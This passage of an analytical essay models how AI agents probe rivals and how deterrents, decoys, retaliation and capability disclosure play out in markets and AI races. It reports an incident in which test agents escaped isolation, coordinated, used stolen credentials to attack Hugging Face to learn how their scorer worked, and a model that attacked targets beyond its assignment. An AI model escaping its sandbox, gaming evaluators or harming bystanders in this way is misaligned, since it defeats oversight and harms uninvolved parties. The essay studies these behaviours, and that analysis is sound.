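In the running example, A's probe affects only A and B. On a platform where agents run for different owners, a probe of B may also slow another agent's work, give B's other rivals information about B, or provoke B into striking back at the wrong agent.

### Three shared deployments

| Deployment | What makes an agent strong | A typical probe | Who bears most of the cost |
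|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer and a seller bargain every week over the same part | Reserves that let it outlast the other if trade stops, such as the buyer's stock or the seller's other customers | The buyer asks for quotes it won't accept, or refuses a fair price once to see how quickly the seller improves it | The seller, which prepares quotes and holds goods back for a sale that never happens |
| Agents compete for capacity on a cluster | The requests it can generate and the scheduler flaws it knows | A burst of odd requests | Neighbors whose jobs slow down, and the operator |
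| One agent defends a company's network and others test it | For the defender, how quickly it notices and shuts out an intruder; for the tester, how far it gets first | An attempt to connect, to see what answers | The defender's owner, which has to investigate every alarm |

In a market, strength is much the same as resolve, but a buyer with an empty warehouse has to give in however determined it is. On networks, the same probe can be a service or an attack, depending on whether the defender's owner agreed to it.

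In all three deployments, the prober bears only a small part of the cost. If a probe costs A 0.01 and its neighbors 0.05, A will consider only the 0.01.

### Probing that nobody planned

An agent can learn to probe without anyone intending it. Suppose A's owner trains it only on profit over many disputes like the running example. In some of them, A happens to send B a burst of requests first, and B's response reveals its type. If A then adjusts its offer to suit that type, it earns an average of 0.59 in those disputes, after the burst's cost of 0.01, and 0.5 in the others. Training will therefore make the bursts more common.

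This works only if A uses what it learns. The untrained models that haggled over rice did worse when they knew more, and an agent like that would just lose the 0.01.

There is some evidence of a similar process in training for test scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this may have made the resulting model more likely to behave similarly when it later took part in an attack on another company. The agents were probing their surroundings rather than a rival, and this account comes from the developer itself.

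### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

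METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents could already produce the hidden string, but they expected the scorer to reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the string was found, so the attack did not raise their scores.

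Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's conclusion is better supported because it draws on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

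The agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought its systems held clues about the scorer. This was certainly probing, but it was not a trial of strength between rivals, since Hugging Face was not competing with them for anything and they had no offer to make that depended on how strong it was. On the cluster, the equivalent would be A breaking into a neighbor's machine because it might hold records of B's past fights. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents will test their rivals, but good evidence that they may seriously harm a bystander for information that turns out to be useless.

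Deployed agents may be much less likely to behave this way. The models in the incident ran with reduced safeguards. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running them with the public product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### Sharing the cost of a test

A perfect probe of B is worth 0.1 to A, so A would not pay 0.15 for one. Two rivals with separate disputes with B can share the result, which is worth 0.2 to them together. Ten rivals splitting the price would pay only 0.015 each. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of copies, and copies can spread the cost of a test in the same way.

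Rivals with different owners would each prefer that someone else take the risk of testing. Copies working towards the same goal may not have this problem. METR found that some agents in the July incident ran experiments that could ruin their own chances at their assigned task, because the results would help the group. Some agents tried to recruit others that had little budget left and so little to lose. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent could not have. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and OpenAI describes agents interfering with each other's work.

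A prober can also sell what it learns. If A is 90 percent sure that B is strong, it will offer 0.6. A prober that discovers B is weak could sell this to A, which would then keep 0.4 more. It could also charge B for keeping quiet, since B would lose that 0.4 if A found out.

Pooling gives B more reason to cheat. Suppose a weak B must give up 1 to fool the probe. B would gain only 0.4 from misleading one rival, so it would not cheat. If three rivals rely on the same result, B would gain 1.2, which is more than it gives up.

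### Decoys

Computer security has well-developed ways to feed false results to probers. A *honeypot* is a decoy system that nobody uses for real work, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied how a defender should use decoys when an attacker can sometimes detect them. Genuine systems normally look busy and decoys look idle, but the defender can disguise either as the other. The attacker sees how busy a system looks and may also notice signs of the disguise. In their numerical example, the attacker detects 90 percent of disguised systems but also wrongly suspects 30 percent of undisguised ones.

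The result depends on how common decoys are. If they make up less than 19 percent of systems, the attacker ignores its suspicions and attacks everything. At 15 percent, for example, about two thirds of the busy-looking systems it suspects are decoys are genuine. Between 19 and 67 percent, it takes its suspicions into account. At 28 percent, it leaves a suspicious busy-looking system alone 83 percent of the time.

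A defender can do better against an attacker that is better at spotting decoys. When a tenth of the systems are decoys, an attacker with a poor detector ignores the detector's warnings and attacks every system. An attacker with a good detector acts on the warnings, so false alarms lead it to leave some genuine systems alone. A defender may therefore gain by letting attackers know that it uses decoys.

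Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, assume more realistically that genuine machines have work to do and can't change how busy they look. In their example, half the genuine machines look busy. Once decoys reach about 29 percent, the attacker leaves quiet machines alone and attacks busy ones 80 percent of the time.

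Both results are calculated from illustrative payoffs, not measured from real attackers. They also rest on the assumption that the defender always wants the attacker to guess wrong. Pawlick and colleagues note that this assumption rules out any separating equilibrium. It fits network defense better than bargaining, where A and B both lose by fighting and a strong B usually has no reason to mislead A. A seller that filled a market with false quotes would also drive away its customers.

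### How large must the penalty be?

Let *V* be the value of a probe to the prober, *c* its cost, *d* the chance that someone detects it and traces it to the prober, and *F* the penalty. The probe pays only if

*V* > *c* + *dF*.

With *V* = 0.1, *c* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.3, the penalty must exceed (0.1 − 0.01)/0.3 = 0.3 to deter the probe. That threshold is three times the probe's value because the prober is caught only 30% of the time.

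If ten rivals pool the result, the probe is worth 1 and the penalty must exceed 3.3. The penalty has to fall on the owner, because the group can choose an agent that was about to finish anyway to run the probe, and banning that agent may not deter the group at all.

But deterring a probe can leave the agents worse off overall. In the running example, A's probe saves 0.1 on average by preventing fights, which outweighs its costs even if A loses 0.01 and its neighbors lose 0.05. If A is already 70 percent sure that B is strong, the probe prevents no fights and only lets A take money from B when B is weak. The probe is then worth 0.12 to A, and deterring it takes a penalty of more than 0.37. A fixed penalty just above 0.3 would therefore stop the useful probe and allow the wasteful one.

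### Five deterrents

| Measure | What it changes | Penalty needed to deter the probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.3 |
| A fee on requests | Raises *c* from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Noise in responses | Makes the result wrong one time in five, which lowers *V* to 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Identifying agents and their owners | Raises *d* from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Reputation records | Supply the penalty, as lost business | 0.3 |
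| Liability | Makes the owner pay the penalty | 0.3 |

Two objections apply to all of these measures to some degree. The first is that harmless requests look like probes. Suppose one unusual request in a hundred is a probe, and a detector flags 30 percent of probes and only 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 unusual requests, it flags 30 probes and 99 harmless ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged requests are harmless.

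The other objection is that retaliating against the wrong agent can start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Mistaken retaliation also weakens deterrence, because if an agent that doesn't probe is still punished with probability *w*, probing raises its expected penalty by only (*d* − *w*)*F*. With *w* = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 0.45 instead of 0.3, and at that threshold innocent agents lose 0.045 on average.

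*A fee* on each request doesn't require accusing any agent of probing, so it can't start a conflict with the wrong one. But every user pays it, and a buyer that honestly compares ten sellers pays it ten times. The operator could charge only agents that send many requests, but a prober could then avoid the fee by dividing its requests among copies of itself.

*Noise* also involves no accusation. If the result is wrong more than 30 percent of the time, the probe is not worth even 0.01 to A, and no further deterrent is needed. But honest customers also get worse answers, and noise can cause fights. If the result is wrong one time in five, A still probes, but mistakes a fifth of strong agents for weak ones and fights them.

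*Identification* burdens honest users less. An owner the platform can contact can explain an odd request, or announce a test in advance as contracted network testers do. But an identity is useful only if nobody else can use it. In the July incident, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them in the attack. They had also taken over a rented machine belonging to another company's customer. A defender that automatically struck back at the apparent source could have hit uninvolved people.

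*Reputation records* are effective if an agent can't return under a new name, as in the models of secret probing. If a known prober loses business worth 0.02 a month, the record deters it only if it lasts more than 15 months. Targets, like probers, can pool what they know. If a prober tests five targets and detections are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one target detects it, but the others learn of this only if targets share records. Records also accumulate false alarms. At the 1 percent error rate above, a busy honest agent would be wrongly flagged five times for every 500 unusual requests, so a record should show how many requests an agent made as well as how many looked suspicious. A rival could also damage B's record by probing others in B's name.

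*Liability* handles both objections best, because the owner owes nothing for a harmless query and a court or operator can investigate before anyone is punished. It also applies to unintended probes and gives the owner a reason to change how it trains its agents. If a probe does 0.05 of harm and the owner has a 0.3 chance of being caught, damages of 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, make the owner's expected payment equal to the harm. A would then still run the useful probe in the running example, but not if it were already 90 percent sure that B was strong, since the information would be worth only 0.04. This rule still allows the wasteful probe at 70 percent, but it does better than a flat penalty large enough to stop both that probe and the useful one.

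Liability is a slow deterrent, and someone has to establish who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). All the agents in that case had one owner. Liability would be harder to assign if 700 agents belonged to 700 owners, and Hammond and colleagues list legal liability for harm that no single AI system caused as a problem that still needs work.

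### Striking back without knowing who else is there

Even if B correctly identifies the prober, other agents may react when B retaliates. The *Dark Forest* argument, named after Liu Cixin's novel, holds that a civilization that detects another should strike it at once. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines this choice for any agent that has located another and doesn't know who else is nearby, including agents on open networks. To survive as long as possible, the agent can strike the other agent, collaborate with it, or do neither. An agent it hasn't noticed might then attack it, help it, or strike the agent it has located.

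Suppose that striking gives the longest expected survival if no unseen agent acts, by a margin of *m* steps. Dam proves that striking remains the better choice, whatever the agent believes about how unseen agents would behave, only if the probability that one of them acts is at most

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here *a* is the chance of surviving a step without being attacked, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. This threshold is always below one half. The same holds when collaborating or doing neither is the best choice.

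In Dam's main example, the located agent is certain to keep attacking. Each of its attacks succeeds 99 percent of the time, a strike against it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and *a* is 0.9. With two later steps, an agent that strikes can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of the three steps, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. The difference is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. With two hundred later steps, the threshold falls to 0.039. Even retaliating against a proven aggressor can therefore be a mistake if there is a modest chance that an unseen agent will get involved.

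The threshold is set for the worst possible belief about the unseen agents, so it doesn't mean that retaliation is usually a mistake, and Dam doesn't recommend a course of action. An agent with good reason to think that bystanders would stay out of the fight or take its side could reasonably strike at a much higher probability. The steep fall to 0.039 also depends on unseen agents being able to help an agent that holds back. If they can't, the threshold over two hundred steps is 0.474.

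An unprovoked strike can even benefit the striker when some agents are unseen. In another of Dam's examples, the strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A strong attacker then expects less to be left to attack, so it goes elsewhere. The striker is present at the start of an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

Distance gives Dam's agents some protection because nobody can react to a strike before news of it arrives. In the main example, which counts six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen agent can respond before the fifth step. B could not count on such a delay, because agents on the same cluster can respond almost immediately. The operator could give B a more complete list of who might respond by admitting only registered agents. But a list of registered accounts would not have revealed the agents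 that attacked Hugging Face, because they were using other people's accounts.

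## Are AI developers safer knowing each other's capabilities?

The companies that build agents like A and B are also rivals, and so are their governments. If they race to be first with a very powerful system, a developer in a hurry may skip safety work and cause an accident that could harm everyone. Knowing a rival's capabilities can make such a disaster more likely, even though learning B's type let A prevent every fight in the running example.

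### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*. A team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution), and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the teams' enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

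Suppose two such enemies know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win by cutting its own below 0.2, and it would rather have a small chance of success than none. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, so that the laggard could at best tie, even by taking no precautions. The chance of a disaster is then 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous.

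If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose *μ*/(*en*), up to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
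|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

The top row illustrates the paper's best-known claim, that the danger grows as teams learn more. With five teams, the race is dangerous whatever they know. The bottom row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. When enmity is low and capability matters less, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

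Armstrong and colleagues justify including the case of total ignorance by noting that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This case describes today's companies less well, since they release several improved models a year.

### When the better team can lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make room for luck. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

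exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, chance alone decides the winner. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 2, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

A highly decisive race is more dangerous than one decided mostly by luck, whether developers know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Knowing no one's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own. Making capabilities public can reduce or increase the danger, because rivals who discover that they are far apart stop cutting corners, while those who discover that they are close cut more. In the paper's main numerical example, with *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6.

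A simplified case shows both effects. Two developers with *e* = 1 each have a capability of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose *m* is 4 and both developers know their capabilities are equal. If one lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, a gain worth *smε*/4. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by *ε*, a loss of *ε*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 2/*m*, so each developer chooses a safety of 0.5 and half of these races end in disaster.

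If two developers know that one is ahead, the stronger one takes every precaution. The weaker one chooses a safety level of 0.32 and wins 22 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is only 15 percent. Level and unequal pairs are equally common, and the average chance of disaster across both is 32 percent. If each developer knows only its own capability, a strong one chooses a safety level of 0.95 and a weak one 0.43, and the average chance of disaster is 21 percent.

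| | Chance of disaster at *m* = 2 | Chance of disaster at *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows any capability | 0 | 7% |
| Each knows only its own | 4.5% | 21% |
| Both know both | 3.9% | 32% |

At *m* = 2, level rivals have no reason to cut corners at all, so public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge.

The order reverses just above *m* = 2 in this case and at 6 in the paper's. The reversal comes at a lower *m* here because half of all pairs are exactly level, which makes public knowledge more dangerous. So there is no single level of decisiveness at which disclosure becomes unsafe, and it can become unsafe even when a small lead is not close to conclusive. The extra danger may also be slight. In the paper's example, it vanishes again as *m* grows without limit, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a risk of 49.5 percent in both conditions.

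### Do real races behave this way?

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases, one of which is the US missile buildup against the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, but learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information would have shown the United States that it was ahead.

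The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its own satellite program. South Africa, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most states that could have built nuclear weapons have instead joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which everyone can see how far they are behind the nuclear powers.

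The four cases match the model's predictions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the cases mostly show how fast states built things, not how many precautions those states skipped. The early history of the atomic bomb is more relevant to safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what was needed. Spending rose steeply, and the United States later carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

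By this reasoning, a race is more decisive when developers can predict what another round of investment will bring. Companies that improve their models by familiar methods might be able to do so, but Emery-Xu and colleagues do not estimate *m* for AI.

Both models also start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, each side takes fewer because its rival gets part of the benefit. With *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and a fully decisive race, two states that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 1 if both contribute equally to the risk.

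### Proving capability is not proving restraint

A state that wins the AI race might use its lead against the others, and a rival that expects this may attack before the race is over. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a lead big enough to make that threat a *decisive strategic advantage* and stress that such a lead may never be technically possible.

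Companies are building the most capable American systems, but a rival may not distinguish them from the government. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power. A company that publishes an impressive result may therefore also be signaling its government's strength.

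Proving capability addresses private information, the first of Fearon's two causes of war, but it does not address the second, the inability to commit, and can make it worse. Suppose a rival would lose 0.2 by launching a preventive attack, and 1 if the United States gained a decisive advantage and abused it. The rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and a 30 percent chance that it would then abuse it. The rival's expected loss from waiting is 0.15, so it waits. If a demonstration raises the first estimate to 90 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.27 and the rival attacks. To prevent this, the United States would also have to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse below about 22 percent.

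### Four ways to signal restraint

Patell and Guest assess four kinds of costly signal, using Quek's classification. To compare them, suppose that dominance would be worth 1 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would reduce either leader's payoff by 0.2.

| Signal | When the leader bears the cost | Can it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
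| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is above 1 |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Yes, if the amount at stake is above 1 |

A restrained leader can't prove its restraint by burning resources, because an aggressive leader would be willing to burn just as much. The restrained leader would burn at most 0.2 to avoid a war, while the aggressive one would burn up to 1.2 because it would also keep its chance to dominate. Strong B couldn't prove its strength by burning resources either, since weak B had more to gain. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail as signals for the same reason.

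Tying hands relies instead on a penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty outweighs the benefits of dominance, even an aggressive leader keeps its promise. Both types then make the same promise, so the rival can't tell which one it faces, but it doesn't need to because either would keep it. A large enough penalty is hard to find. The usual one is a damaged reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might be unable to punish a country that had become dominant.

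Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they put material assets at stake. For example, the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a country that powerful AI had made enormously rich might consider the loss trivial, and its military advantage might let it retake the chips by force. If the host had to return the chips on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and far outside normal security policy.

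A leader's intentions may also change after it signals. A new president might not share the old one's views, and overwhelming power could tempt either of them. Only making abuse impossible would fully solve this, for instance with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The leader would then have to prove that it had no other weapons or secret AI systems, and it is very hard to prove that something does not exist.

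Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are merely uncertain. In the example, the United States only has to lower the rival's fear of abuse from 30 percent to 22 percent, and several weak measures together might be enough. But some of these measures also reveal capability. For example, new oversight rules for secret weapons designed by AI would suggest that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

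### What developers revealed in 2026

Much of what rivals know about each other's AI comes from what the developers publish. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. That score used the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day, the foundation reported a score of 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

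Rivals have good reason to believe both scores, because an outside organization produced them. The lower score is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The higher score may better indicate what OpenAI can achieve with its own tools. Neither measures how well the model does AI research, which is likely to matter more in a race.

In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that the public cannot use. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can confirm those results without trusting OpenAI. The company warned that the other results could contain errors. But rivals cannot see the model's failures, just as they could not see B's when it solved a hard task in public. They also don't know how much computing or help the model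 needed, and they cannot run it to find out.

An announced safety threshold is a coarser measure. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. A rival can learn from this that the model passed the threshold, but not by how much, and levels at different companies may not match. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, so a rival with an ordinary account can't test the claim. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version with the cyber safeguards off. That version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model. These figures reflect how the model behaves as well as what it can do.

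Rivals have even less evidence to judge by when a developer reports that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An ability is harder to rule out than to confirm, as with B's examiner, so rivals have to trust that Anthropic's tests would have detected it.

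### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check some of what stays hidden. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press (2026) described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

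These are promises so far, and their value to a rival depends on what the evaluators may see and whom they may tell. The race models suggest that evaluators should be readier to report on precautions than on capabilities. In the earlier example of two evenly matched developers at *m* = 4, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took every precaution, each would expect 0.5, but either could then raise its own payoff to 0.55 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.8. An evaluator that could detect and report the cut would help them both maintain full precautions, provided that a developer caught reducing its precautions had something to lose. The evaluator could do this without publishing anything about who was ahead.

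There is still a case for disclosing capabilities. Fear of a rival's progress can drive a race by itself, as it did with the imaginary Soviet missiles. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. A developer that is further behind than its rivals think could calm them if it found a convincing way to prove its lack of ability. Governments and the public also need to know what these systems can do, whatever the effect on the race.

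The case against sharing capabilities is strongest when rivals are close and bitterly opposed, or when the disclosure makes a decisive advantage look likely. A demonstration can also show competitors that an approach works and is worth copying. An evaluator might avoid some of this harm by reporting only to a regulator, or by disclosing only that a model meets a safety standard. Cryptographic proofs could confirm particular test scores without exposing the model, but the scores themselves may alarm a rival.

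### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers.

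On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States and China expect to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Bessent was due to travel to China for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on November 18 and 19, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

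Exchanging testing methods could show each side how the other looks for dangerous abilities without showing which models have them, so the plan does not yet give either government verified information about the other's strength. If the race models are right, that may be a sensible place to start, because better tests can make both sides' systems safer without revealing how close the race is.

The incident channel is likely to carry more sensitive facts. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Such a warning could stop the other side from mistaking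 an accident for an attack, but it would also reveal that the sender has an agent capable of the break-in. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two governments protect such information.
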